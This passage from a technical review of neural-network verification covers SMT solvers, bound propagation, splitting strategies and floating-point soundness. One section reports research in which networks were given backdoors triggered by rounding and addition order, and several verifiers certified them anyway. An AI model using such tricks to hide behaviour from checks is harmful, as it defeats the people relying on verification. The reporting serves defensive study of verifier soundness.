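For ẋ = −x + x³ with V = x² and r = 1.9, the original condition is 2x⁴ ≤ 1.9x², which holds up to about |x| = 0.97. The stronger condition, 6x² ≤ 1.9, holds only up to about |x| = 0.56. The provable region is smaller, but the proof covers the equilibrium itself, with no excluded ball around it.

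Another approach simplifies the dynamics. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, train a network N to approximate the system's equations f and prove a bound e on the error. The query asks for a state where |f(x) − N(x)| > e. If it is unsat, every trajectory of the original system is also a trajectory of

ẋ = N(x) + d, with |d| ≤ e.

When N uses ReLU, this new system is linear on each piece, and a tool for piecewise linear systems can check its safety. A proof of safety also applies to the original equations, because d accounts for the approximation error. *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (2023) extends the method to piecewise constant and smooth networks.

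The difficulty moves to the error query. Suppose f(x) = sin x and N(x) = 0.9x on the interval from 0 to 1. The largest error is about 0.0585, at x = 1. An error bound of e = 0.1 leaves a margin of about 0.04, but e = 0.06 leaves only about 0.0015. A tighter abstraction makes the safety proof more useful but the query harder. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) identifies this check as the method's main bottleneck and replaces the SMT solver with bound propagation.

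For ReLU certificates, a program can list the linear pieces of the network and check each one. *Hyperlyve* (2026) does this for Lyapunov functions with one hidden layer and is sound and complete. A second paper on the method, also called *Hyperlyve* (2026), extends it to deep networks. The number of pieces then limits how large a network can be verified. In the experiments in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, listing the pieces took much longer than the checks, which included the calls to dReal.

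Researchers still use dReal for new certificates. *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses it to search for counterexamples during training. For larger networks, recent work has moved to other verifiers. Vertovec and colleagues report that dReal timed out even on a network with two layers of 64 neurons. *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2025) extends LyZNet, keeps dReal only for the quadratic function, and checks the network with α,β-CROWN.

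### Why the published times are hard to compare

Researchers choose networks that their solver can handle. Wei and colleagues make this point about earlier dReal studies, which used two-layer networks (counting the output layer). Peruffo and colleagues alternate linear and polynomial layers to keep the degree low, and Fossil rounds coefficients before verification. These are sensible ways to get a proof, but the resulting verification times do not predict how long a solver would need for a network trained without verification in mind.

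Averages may also leave out failed runs. Edwards and colleagues report success rates but average only over successful runs, so the 52-second mean for their eight-state benchmark excludes three failures. The effect is larger in the three-state system of Wei and colleagues, where dReal proved the decrease condition in about 107 seconds in one run and exceeded an hour in the other three. Even if each timeout is counted as only one hour, the mean is about 2,700 seconds.

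The time limits also differ. Peruffo and colleagues stop after 60 seconds, so they would count a query that needs ten minutes as unsolved, while Wei and colleagues would count it as solved. Some reported times cover a single query, LyZNet's include repeated queries to find the largest provable region, and others include training.

Z3 and dReal are especially hard to compare on this evidence. Peruffo and colleagues used dReal for four benchmarks and Z3 for four others, so their table has no benchmark timed with both solvers. Abate and colleagues report that their method with Z3 succeeded on far larger regions than the method of Chang and colleagues with dReal. But the two methods also differ in their activations and training, so the solver may not explain the result.

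Times can differ widely even for the same network architecture. Edwards and colleagues compared two versions of Fossil on a barrier with two layers of ten sigmoid neurons. The mean time fell from 102 seconds with the older version to 14 with the newer one, and the success rate rose from 50 to 100 percent. They credit better training, better use of counterexamples and improved software.

### A fair scaling test

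A useful test would start from one baseline and change one factor at a time. The margin needs particular care because each newly trained network has a different one, but the experimenter can control it without changing the network by adjusting the threshold in the safety condition. For example, if a network's smallest output over the region is 0.25, the conditions "output above 0.24", "above 0.249" and "above 0.2499" have margins of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. The condition "output above 0.26" is false, so its query is satisfiable.

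The baseline could be a single layer of 24 tanh neurons on a two-state system, with a margin of 0.01 and δ = 0.00001. The other experiments would then look like this:

| Factor | Values | How to keep the rest fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 6, 12, 24, 48 and 96 neurons | Reset the threshold so that the margin stays 0.01 |
| Depth | 24, 12 + 12, 8 + 8 + 8, 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 | Same total number of neurons and same margin |
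| State variables | 2, 4, 6 and 8 | Couple one to four copies of the same pendulum |
| Margin | 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 | Same network, different threshold |
| δ | 0.001 to 0.000001 | Same query |
| Satisfiable or not | Threshold just above or below the minimum | Same network |
| Condition | V > 0 and V̇ < 0 | Same certificate and region, same margin |

The outputs also need a common scale, for example by dividing each network's output by its range. Wei and colleagues warn that shrinking a Lyapunov function while keeping δ fixed can make verification look faster when the result has only become less precise.

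Each setting needs at least ten seeds, because runs vary so much. The solver version, encoding, machine, and time and memory limits should stay the same. The report should list solver time separately from training time and give separate counts of proofs, real violations, spurious delta-sat answers, timeouts and memory failures. The median can then include unsolved runs, since it is still a definite number if four out of ten runs time out and can be given as "over the limit" if six do.

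Some of the test networks should be trained in the ordinary way, without trying to make them easy to verify. Otherwise the test measures how well the training method and solver work together, which is useful for designing certificates but not for judging an existing network.

### Language models and conditions without a formula

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 20 million times as many as the perception network in the table. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion, more than 100 million times as many as the perception network. Language models also have far more inputs than the three in dReal's largest perception query. GPT-3 represents each token, a word or part of a word, by 12,288 numbers, so a 100-token prompt has over 1.2 million inputs.

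Some conditions on a language model could still be written as a query, such as "for every small change to the numbers representing this prompt, the probability of this next token stays below 0.01". The network consists of known functions, and both the region and the condition are precise. However, the query is too large for current solvers to complete a proof.

Other conditions have no such formula. Serrano and colleagues give the example of a classifier that must recognise pedestrians correctly. Verifying it would require a mathematical definition of which pixel arrays show a pedestrian, and they consider such a definition impossible. "The model never gives harmful advice" has the same problem, since no known formula separates harmful text from harmless text. Whether advice causes harm also depends on what the reader does with it, and no equations describe that the way equations of motion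 describe a pendulum.

One could train a second network to score harmfulness and verify that the score stays below a threshold. The query would then be precise, but the proof would cover only the second network's scores. If that network gave a low score to a dangerous answer, the solver could correctly return unsat even though the language model produces that answer.

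## Verifying larger networks with bound propagation

Interval arithmetic treats repeated occurrences of a variable as independent, which loosens the bounds and is a large part of why dReal needs so many splits on a neural network. Linear bound propagation avoids much of this looseness by enclosing each neuron's output between two linear functions of the network's inputs, so terms that depend on the same input can partly cancel.

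### Linear bounds through a tanh layer

The earlier example was f(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x) for x between 0.5 and 1. Interval arithmetic gave a lower bound of exactly 0, so the solver had to split the interval to prove f(x) > 0.

For positive inputs tanh is concave, so its curve lies above the chord between any two of its points and below each of its tangents. A chord for the first term and a tangent at x = 0.75 for the second give

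- tanh(2x) ≥ 0.7616 + 0.4049(x − 0.5)
- tanh(x) ≤ 0.6351 + 0.5966(x − 0.75)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

f(x) ≥ 0.2756 − 0.1917(x − 0.5).

The right side is smallest at x = 1, where it is about 0.180. This is close to the true minimum of 0.202 and high enough to prove the condition without a split. For the harder condition f(x) > 0.2, linear bounds need two splits, whereas the interval test needed six.

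*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes the general procedure, which works backwards from the output. The output is a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. The procedure replaces each neuron in that sum with its lower line if its weight is positive and its upper line if its weight is negative, as −tanh(x) needed an upper line in the example. This leaves a weighted sum of the previous layer's neurons, and the procedure repeats the step until only the inputs remain.

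The result is a bound of the form h(x) ≥ A · x + c. If each input may differ from a point x₀ by at most ε, the smallest value of the right side is

A · x₀ − ε(|A₁| + … + |Aₙ|) + c.

The procedure needs an interval for a neuron's input before it can choose that neuron's two lines. It computes this interval by treating the neuron as the output and running the same calculation.

### Bounds on gradients and products

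A derivative condition multiplies the certificate's gradient by the dynamics, so verifying it requires bounds on the gradient as well as on the certificate's value. Vertovec and colleagues extend linear bound propagation to the gradient. They enclose each activation function's derivative between two lines and handle products with McCormick bounds, which come from global optimisation.

Suppose u is at least u₀ and v is at least v₀. Then (u − u₀)(v − v₀) ≥ 0, and multiplying out gives

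uv ≥ u₀v + v₀u − u₀v₀.

The right side contains no product of variables. The upper ends of the two intervals give a second lower bound in the same way. Any weighted average of the two bounds is also a valid lower bound. Vertovec and colleagues weight them equally.

For a small example, let B(x) = tanh x and ẋ = x, with x between 0.5 and 1. Then Ḃ = (1 − tanh² x) · x. The first factor lies between about 0.42 and 0.786, so interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.42 · 0.5 = 0.21. The McCormick bound with u = 1 − tanh² x and v = x is

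Ḃ ≥ 0.42x + 0.5(1 − tanh² x) − 0.21.

On this interval, 1 − tanh² x is at least 1.145 − 0.733x. Substituting that line gives Ḃ ≥ 0.0535x + 0.3625, which is at least 0.389, compared with the true minimum of 0.393. Linear bounds are much tighter here because they reflect how one factor falls as the other rises.

The gradient of a deeper network is a product of matrices, one per layer. Vertovec and colleagues start with the last two matrices, bound their product with McCormick's inequalities, and continue towards the first layer. They replace the dynamics with a tangent approximation plus a bound on its error. For example, when x is between 0.5 and 1, the tangent to sin x at 0.75 is off by at most 0.027. Finally, they use McCormick's inequalities again to bound the product of the gradient and the dynamics.

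Bound propagation produces a linear function of the state that never exceeds the left side of the control barrier condition. A linear function on a triangle has its minimum at a corner, so checking the condition on a whole triangle only requires evaluating the function at the three corners.

### Splitting undecided regions

Vertovec and colleagues cover the state space with simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. For each simplex there are three possible outcomes:

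1. The bounds prove the required conditions throughout the simplex, so it needs no more work. For safe states, it is enough that B is negative or that the barrier condition holds. For unsafe states, B must be negative.
2. The opposite bounds prove a violation somewhere in the simplex. B is then not a valid control barrier function.
3. Neither set of bounds is tight enough. The method cuts the simplex in two across its longest edge and checks both halves.

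A violation found this way is real, unlike a delta-sat answer, which may be spurious, because the property fails there even under the most favourable bounds. The simplices don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor (GPU) can compute the bounds for many of them at once.

### Vertovec and colleagues' comparison with dReal

Vertovec and colleagues tested the method on six tanh networks. For four of them, they also ran dReal on the identical trained network.

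| Benchmark | System | Hidden layers | Linear bounds | Regions | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier 2 | 2 states, exp and sine | 64 + 64 | 1.66 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
| Barrier 3 | 2 states, cubic | 64 + 64 | 5.83 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
| Barrier 4 | drone avoiding an obstacle | 64 + 64 | 25 s | 25,446 | timed out |
| Darboux | 2 states, quadratic | 128 + 256 + 128 | 145 s | 9,142 | timed out |
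| 2D-Control | 2 states, 2 control inputs | 64 + 64 + 8 | 5.86 s | 4,608 | no result |
| Cart-Pole | 4 states, 1 control input | 64 + 64 | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | no result |

The new method certified the whole state space in all six cases. It was about 380 times as fast as dReal on Barrier 2 and about 310 times as fast on Barrier 3. Some of that advantage comes from hardware, because the new method used a GPU, a modest Nvidia GTX 1060, while dReal runs on the CPU. The paper does not report the new method's times without the GPU.

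The paper also gives neither dReal's time limit nor its δ. The limit must have been at least 1,820 seconds, since dReal took that long on Barrier 3. If the same limit applied throughout, the new method was at least 70 times as fast on Barrier 4 and at least 12 times as fast on Darboux.

dReal's two successes are notable too. Those networks have 128 hidden neurons, about twice as many as the largest in most published dReal proofs. A network with two layers of 64 neurons is therefore not always out of dReal's reach.

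We can learn little about dReal from the missing results for the two control problems, because one can remove the control inputs by hand, as in the earlier single-input example. In 2D-Control, each input lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and acts on one state variable, so the best inputs contribute (|∂B/∂x₁| + |∂B/∂x₂|)/2 to Ḃ.

The region counts help separate the effect of network size from that of dimension. Barrier 2 took about 1.2 milliseconds per region and Darboux about 16. The Darboux network has about 15 times as many weights, so the time per region grew roughly in proportion. Cart-Pole took 0.7 milliseconds per region but needed about 2,100 times as many regions as Barrier 2, whose hidden layers are the same size. The systems differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests that a larger network mainly increases the time per region, while extra state variables multiply the number of regions.

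One formula in the paper's appendix needs correcting before reuse. When a tanh neuron's input can be negative or positive, the appendix uses the tangent at the left endpoint as the lower line. On the interval from −0.1 to 1, this line reaches about 0.99 at the right endpoint, where tanh is 0.76, so it isn't a lower bound. A line through the left endpoint with the smaller of the two endpoint slopes is always a valid lower bound. The appendix's upper line has the mirror-image problem.

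An invalid line could lead to a false proof. dReal's answers independently confirm the results for Barrier 2 and Barrier 3. The other four results come only from the new method, so anyone who relies on them should check which lines the public code uses.

### Splitting neurons instead of inputs

Splitting the state space works for two or four variables, but not for an image with thousands of inputs. The alternative is to split a neuron's range. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) developed a family of such algorithms for ReLU networks and showed that earlier verification methods were special cases. If the bounds cannot decide a query, the algorithm picks a ReLU and considers its active and inactive cases separately. The ReLU is linear in each case, so its relaxation error disappears.

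α,β-CROWN builds on this idea. It adjusts the slopes of the bounding lines to tighten the result (the α) and uses Lagrange multipliers to enforce the restrictions that come from splits (the β). Until Shi and colleagues extended it, α,β-CROWN could split only ReLUs. Their extension, GenBaB, also splits neurons that feed into tanh, sine, multiplication and other nonlinear functions.

A ReLU has one natural place to split, at zero, but a tanh neuron does not. Suppose a tanh neuron's input lies between 0 and 4, and the chord bounds the curve from below while the tangent at the midpoint bounds it from above. The area between the two lines is about 1.86. Splitting at the midpoint, 2, reduces the total area to 0.59, but splitting at 1.3 reduces it to 0.34, because the curve bends mostly on the left. GenBaB calculates good splitting points in advance and stores them in a table. This took 55 seconds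 for a tanh network and up to about 13 minutes for the more complicated architectures, but it is done only once per network.

GenBaB must also choose which neuron to split. Recomputing all the bounds for every candidate would take too long, so it estimates each split's benefit from linear bounds it saved during the first pass.

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on small colour images, asking whether a change of at most 1/255 in each input could alter the predicted class. They removed cases that simple bound propagation could prove and cases where an attack found a violation. The table gives the number proved out of 100 remaining cases, with a limit of 300 seconds each. The networks, which they label 4 × 100, have four layers with 100 neurons per hidden layer.

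| Activation | α,β-CROWN without splitting | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 28 | 58 |
| Tanh | 25 | 49 |
| Sine | 4 | 60 |
| GeLU | 44 | 82 |

On the sine network, a basic version of splitting proved only 9 cases. Choosing neurons with the new estimate raised this to 56, and the stored splitting points added another 4. Deeper networks remain difficult. On a tanh network with six layers instead of four, splitting raised the number of proved cases only from 6 to 10.

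Attacks can also reveal errors in verifiers. On one sigmoid network for handwritten digits, an attack found violations in 8 of 100 cases, so no sound verifier could prove more than 92. Published results for an extension of Marabou included 96 proofs. Shi and colleagues conclude that this result is probably not entirely valid.

GenBaB also handles conditions that go beyond a network's output. In one benchmark, a network produces an operating plan for electric power plants, and the query checks the plan against physical constraints that contain sines, products and squares. GenBaB proved 22 of the 23 cases, and an attack found a counterexample to the other. α,β-CROWN without splitting proved 16.

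Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) use α,β-CROWN as a common framework for verifying the stability and safety of controllers. They took this approach because many earlier methods depended on a particular form of system or certificate, or scaled poorly to high-dimensional neural systems.

Training also has to change for such systems, because a random sample of states from a box becomes less useful as the dimension grows. The region of attraction occupies a shrinking share of the box. For example, a ball that touches every side of its box fills 79 percent of it in two dimensions but only 0.25 percent in ten. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling and Iterative Domain Expansion* (2025) addresses this with Zubov's theorem, which describes the exact region of attraction as a level set of a particular Lyapunov function. The method chooses training states by gradient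 descent instead of sampling them uniformly, and enlarges the training region as it learns. The first stage produces a mostly working controller and an estimated Lyapunov function, which the second stage refines.

### Whether the splitting must end

For smooth functions, linear bounds improve quickly as regions shrink. In the tanh example, the lower bound next to x = 1 was too low by 0.0227 on a region of width 0.5, 0.0054 at width 0.25 and 0.0013 at width 0.125. Each halving of the width reduced the error to about a quarter, whereas with the simple interval test it eventually reduces the error only to about half.

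Suppose the error on a region of width w is at most Cw² for some constant C. If a condition f(x) > 0 holds with margin m, the bounds prove it on every region where Cw² < m, so the splitting must end. If f is negative somewhere, an upper bound eventually falls below zero and proves the violation. Given enough time, the method therefore decides every such condition unless the minimum of f is exactly zero. The worst-case running time still grows quickly with dimension. With four state variables, reducing the margin to a quarter halves the required width and can multiply the number of regions by 16.

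If the minimum is zero, the splitting may continue forever. A cutoff can prevent this by stopping the search when a region is still undecided but its upper and lower bounds on f differ by less than δ. The lower bound is then at most 0, so f is below δ throughout the region, which justifies a delta-sat answer. With this rule, a method whose bounds converge and allow for rounding errors is delta-complete for such conditions.

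Vertovec and colleagues do not claim this. Their theorem establishes soundness, meaning that B is a valid control barrier function whenever the linear conditions hold. Their splitting procedure has no such cutoff.

Convergence can also fail because the derivative of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 where its input changes sign. The tightest bounds on the derivative over any region containing such a point are 0 and 1, however small the region. Splitting the state space may therefore never settle whether a derivative condition holds.

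Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, show that these points can't simply be ignored. Their example has the dynamics

ẋ₁ = x₁ + u, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 5x₂,

with the barrier B = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂| and no limit on the input u. Wherever the gradient exists, some input satisfies the barrier condition. But near the point (0, 1), keeping B from falling requires u to be at most about −5 on the right and at least about 5 on the left. No single input does both, and the state escapes upwards.

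Zhang and colleagues therefore list the network's linear pieces along the boundary of the region where B is nonnegative, using interval and linear bounds to discard pieces that cannot touch that boundary. They then solve a nonlinear optimisation problem on each remaining piece and at each place where pieces meet. This gives an exact criterion that does not depend on the gradient bounds converging.

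An algorithm that splits the neurons of a ReLU network can work through every combination of active and inactive neurons, because there are finitely many. A tanh neuron never becomes exactly linear, however many times the algorithm splits its range, so no fixed number of splits is sure to be enough. GenBaB therefore stops at a time limit and counts any case still undecided as a failure.

The methods therefore leave a user with different information when they cannot decide a region:

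| Method | What it splits | What happens if a region stays undecided |
|---|---|---|
| dReal | boxes of variable values | once a box is small enough, dReal stops the whole search and returns it as delta-sat |
| Vertovec and colleagues | simplices of states | the method keeps splitting, and can report what share of the state space it has certified |
| GenBaB | ranges of neurons | it keeps splitting until the time limit, then reports failure |

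dReal's answer comes with a guarantee about one small box, but leaves the boxes it has not examined undecided. The certified share from Vertovec and colleagues' method is more useful for deciding where to retrain a certificate or whether to claim a smaller region. A failure from GenBaB says nothing about how close the network is to a violation.

### When an SMT solver is still the better choice

Bound propagation requires the condition to be written as a calculation from the inputs to a result that must be positive. Simple logic can be written this way, since "P > 0 and Q > 0" means that the minimum of P and Q is positive, and "or" becomes a maximum. An SMT solver is better suited to a query with hundreds of interacting alternatives, because it can learn from one contradiction to rule out many other combinations.

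An SMT solver also accepts relations that give no formula for computing one quantity from another. If a physical model contains the equation y³ + y = x, the user can add it to the query unchanged. A bound-propagation tool needs both a way to compute y from x and linear bounds on the result.

Each new function needs its own linear bounds, and a mistake in them can produce a false proof, as the tanh formula in the appendix shows. Shi and colleagues had to develop new bounds for sine and GeLU. dReal already supports less common functions, including arcsin, and can combine them without a new relaxation for each query. Its exists-forall extension can also search for unknown coefficients, whereas the bound-propagation methods described here check a network with fixed weights.

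A user could combine the two approaches by running bound propagation first and passing only the undecided regions to dReal, with the original formula restricted to each one. Interval arithmetic gives much tighter bounds on small regions, so dReal may finish some of them quickly.

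## Checking that the proof covers the network that runs

An unsat answer applies to a formula over the real numbers. The system can still fail because the deployed program computes in floating point, the solver has a bug, or the equations for the physical system are wrong. A smaller δ doesn't help with any of these problems, and each needs its own check.

### How the order of addition changes the output

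In exact arithmetic, a neuron with weights 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴ and no activation function outputs 1 when its three inputs are all 1. 32-bit floating-point numbers have 24 significant bits, so just above 2²⁴ (16,777,216) they can represent only even integers. A 32-bit program that adds from left to right rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴, subtracts 2²⁴ and outputs 0. If it adds the first and third terms before the second, it outputs 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, both orders give 1.

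For the condition "the output is above 0.5", a solver correctly returns unsat with a margin of 0.5, yet the deployed program may output 0. Users rarely choose the order of addition, which depends on the software library, the hardware and even the number of inputs the program processes at once.

The experiments in *No Soundness in the Real World* used neurons of this kind to trigger backdoors in a network that classifies handwritten digits. The network classified 98.11 percent of test images correctly with the backdoor inactive and 0.11 percent with it active. In PyTorch on a GPU, one version failed when it processed images one at a time but worked normally in batches of ten.

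The paper tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, including β-CROWN, a component of α,β-CROWN. A verifier passed if it certified none of the 100 images.

| What triggers the backdoor | Configurations that missed it | Active in a tested environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Different number format | 10 of 10 | yes |
| Order of addition, easy version | 0 of 10 | yes |
| Order of addition, harder version | 6 of 10 | yes |
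| Order of addition, hardest version | 10 of 10 | no |

These verifiers aim to compute an interval that contains the exact real-valued output, but such an interval can miss the output that the program produces. The interval also contains the program's output if the interval arithmetic follows the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules as the program. The paper proves that this guarantee fails for some inputs if the order is unknown. dReal was not among the tools examined, but its outward rounding also guarantees only that the interval contains the real-valued result.

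An attacker has to design such networks, so the results do not show how often rounding invalidates a proof for an ordinary network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for such failures in three ordinary image classifiers. A verifier using exact arithmetic had certified that small changes to an image could not alter the predicted class. At the usual sizes of change, a search found no test image for which rounding made the certificate false. Counterexamples appeared only for specially constructed images and changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶.

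Murray then added a million to every neuron in the digit classifier's last hidden layer and cancelled the addition in the output layer. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, but the rounding errors grew about a millionfold. The verifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images, and the search refuted 24 of those certificates. On a similarly altered classifier for colour photographs, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9 percent. Rounding may therefore be harmless in many ordinary networks, but a verifier that doesn't account for it can't be used to identify them.

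### Why δ does not cover rounding

The δ-weakening relaxes only the solver's query, so an unsat answer proves the original safety condition with no margin for differences between the program's output and the formula's, however large δ is. The user has to add that margin to the safety condition.

Let f(x) be the network's exact output, and suppose the program's output differs from it by at most E everywhere in the region. To prove that the program's output is positive, the query should be f(x) ≤ E instead of f(x) ≤ 0. An unsat answer then shows that f(x) > E throughout the region, so the program's output is positive there. A delta-complete solver must return unsat if f(x) > E + δ everywhere in the region.

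The earlier network y = 4 tanh(3x), with x between 0 and 0.5 and the condition y < 3.625, shows the calculation in 32-bit arithmetic:

1. The product 3x is at most 1.5, so rounding changes it by at most about 9 × 10⁻⁸.
2. The slope of tanh is at most 1, so tanh does not enlarge this error. Suppose the library's tanh adds an error of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ of its own.
3. Multiplying by 4 is exact in binary arithmetic but scales the error to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶.

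With E rounded up to 0.000002, the query becomes 4 tanh(3x) ≥ 3.624998. The original margin was about 0.0044, so the solver must still return unsat at δ = 0.001.

### Computing the rounding bound for a whole network

In 32-bit arithmetic, a single operation has a relative error of at most 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸, unless the result is extremely small or too large to represent. For a sum of n products, added in any order, the error is at most about n · 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of the products' absolute values. A neuron with 100 products whose absolute values add up to 5 therefore has an error of at most about 0.00003. For the neuron with weights 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴, the bound is about 6, which is larger than the exact output of 1, so the strengthened query correctly fails.

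Murray carries such bounds through the network layer by layer. The input has no rounding error because the proof covers only inputs that the number format can represent. At each layer, the method multiplies the previous error bound by slightly more than the spectral norm of the weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch a vector, and adds the new rounding error. It also checks that no value can overflow.

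For a classifier, let g be the computed gap between the highest score and another score at an image x. Let L be a Lipschitz constant for the exact gap, and r the largest permitted change to the image. The certificate requires

g − Lr − E₁ − E₂ > 0

for every other class. E₁ bounds the rounding error in the gap at x, and E₂ bounds it at every image within distance r. Both are necessary because the argument starts from a computed gap at x, passes to exact arithmetic to use the Lipschitz constant, and returns to a computed gap at the changed image.

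A user can tighten the bounds before deployment by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring how far the 32-bit values deviate. The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified in 32-bit arithmetic.

| Classifier | Ignoring rounding | With rounding bound | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
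| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS-1024 (particle physics) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST-ByClass (62 characters) | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST-Balanced (47 characters) | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is much larger than the 1.2 points lost on EMNIST-ByClass, which uses the same architecture, so network size does not explain it. Rounding error grows with the norm of the input vector, which is about 207 times the permitted change for CIFAR-10 and 35 times for EMNIST-ByClass. In 16-bit arithmetic, the method certified nothing.

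The method rejected every false certificate from Murray's earlier searches. The proof assistant Rocq checked the theory, but not the roughly 2,000 lines of Python that apply it. The theory also assumes standard rounding, so it may not cover special accelerator hardware or operations that combine several steps.

The theory also excludes networks with tanh or sigmoid neurons, because it requires activations that add no rounding error, such as ReLU. Murray expects that an extra error term would be enough to include them, as in the tanh example above. That term needs a reliable bound on the library function's error, which can be hard to find. For a 32-bit function of one variable, a program can find the bound by testing all 4.3 billion possible inputs.

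### Verifying the C code directly

Another approach is to verify the program itself with a tool that reasons about floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tests eight such tools. One of its examples is SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases as x increases in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic it can decrease, for example from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029.

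The NeuroCodeBench 2.0 benchmark contains 912 C programs, 450 labelled safe and 462 labelled unsafe. The programs range from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each tool had 900 seconds of processor time and 15 GB of memory per program.

| Tool | Correct | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
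| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the tools were correct on 11 percent of the programs, wrong on 3 percent and undecided on the rest. Most wrong verdicts were false alarms, but PeSCo declared ten unsafe programs safe. The average tool solved 42 percent of the programs containing a single network layer, but only 3 percent of those with reinforcement-learning networks.

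Part of the difficulty is that C's mathematical library does not fix the exact results of functions such as exp and tanh. Manino and colleagues therefore added explicit code for these functions to the 180 programs that call them. With code from the MUSL library, CBMC and Pinaka lost almost all their wrong verdicts and kept nearly all their correct ones. CPAChecker and PeSCo gave more verdicts, but most were wrong. ESBMC solved fewer programs, probably because it had more code to analyse.

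Newer versions have not improved steadily. ESBMC's 2025 version solved 231 programs correctly but got ten wrong, while the 2026 version solved 114 and got none wrong. For now, these tools are more useful for checking a single activation function or layer than a whole controller. For a whole controller, a real-valued proof with a separate rounding bound is more practical.

### Errors in the solver

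Bugs in verification tools have caused wrong answers. Manino and colleagues, who all help develop ESBMC, report that a faulty algorithm in older versions of the tool contributed to a peak of 295 wrong verdicts on their benchmark. Nobody noticed the fault until they released the benchmark's first version. *No Soundness in the Real World* also includes a network that other researchers designed to cause numerical errors inside verifiers. It misled three of the eight tools, all of which use numerical optimisation.

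One protection is to have a separate program check the solver's proof, as in the earlier tests on the Kepler formulas. According to dReal's website, the "--proof" option saves a proof after an unsat answer, and the "proofcheck.sh" script checks it.

Gao and colleagues give a sample run for the query y = x and y = x², with x between 1.5 and 2 and y between 1 and 2. The solver rules out x in [1.7, 2], then [1.6, 1.7], then [1.5, 1.6], because x² is greater than 2 on each interval. The proof combines these three results with claims that the intervals cover [1.5, 2]. The length of the proof grows in proportion to the number of solver steps.

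If a bug makes the solver discard a box that contains a solution, the proof contains a false claim, which a correct checker cannot confirm. The user therefore does not have to trust the pruning code, but still has to trust:

- the checker's interval arithmetic, including its bounds on functions such as sin and tanh. If the checker and solver call the same faulty library, both may make the same mistake;
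- the step that combines the results when the query contains "or", which needs a proof from the SAT solver as well;
- the translation of the network and safety condition into the formula.

*Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) describes dReal's proofs as easy to check in an interactive theorem prover and suitable for certifying control designs. But in the Kepler tests, the checker validated only about two thirds of the unsat answers. According to dReal's website, the checker may also never finish, so the user should set a time limit.

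Current users may not have the feature at all. The list of options in the README for dReal 4 includes none for producing proofs.

Without a proof file, the best available check is a second tool that uses a different method. If dReal and a bound-propagation tool both prove the condition, the result is less likely to be due to a bug in one of them, although they may share a mathematical library whose bugs could affect both. The deliberately false conditions used to test an encoding can also expose solver bugs.

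### Disturbances and errors in the physical model

A proof about ẋ = f(x) does not cover wind, friction or an inaccurate mass unless the formula includes them. The usual method is to add a variable for the unknown effect and bound it. Suppose a controller is meant to produce ẋ = −x, but a disturbance d of at most 0.1 acts on the system:

ẋ = −x + d.

With V = x², the derivative query is

0.2 ≤ |x| ≤ 1, −0.1 ≤ d ≤ 0.1, 2x(−x + d) ≥ 0.

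The solver returns unsat because V̇ is at most −0.04, a value it reaches at |x| = 0.2 under the largest outward disturbance. Every trajectory that starts with |x| ≤ 1 therefore reaches |x| ≤ 0.2 and stays there. The proof also covers disturbances that change over time, because the solver checks every permitted d at every state.

If the query starts at |x| = 0.05 instead, it has a real solution, because V̇ is +0.005 at x = 0.05 and d = 0.1. No other certificate can prove convergence to zero either, because a constant disturbance of 0.1 makes the system settle at x = 0.1.

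Other errors enter the query in a similar way:

- **Unknown constants:** a mass between 0.9 and 1.1 kg becomes a variable with those bounds.
- **Rounding in the controller:** the formula adds an error e to the control input, with |e| ≤ E. The certificate needs no rounding bound because it never runs on the deployed system.
- **Sensor error:** the network receives x + s, while the equations of motion still use x.
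- **Delay:** if the state changes by at most 2 units per second and the controller updates 100 times a second, its last measurement is at most 0.02 units out of date. This amount can be added to the bound on s.

Each new variable makes the search harder, so it helps to combine errors that act in the same place. In the example, d and e both add to ẋ, so one variable with a bound of 0.1 + E can replace them.

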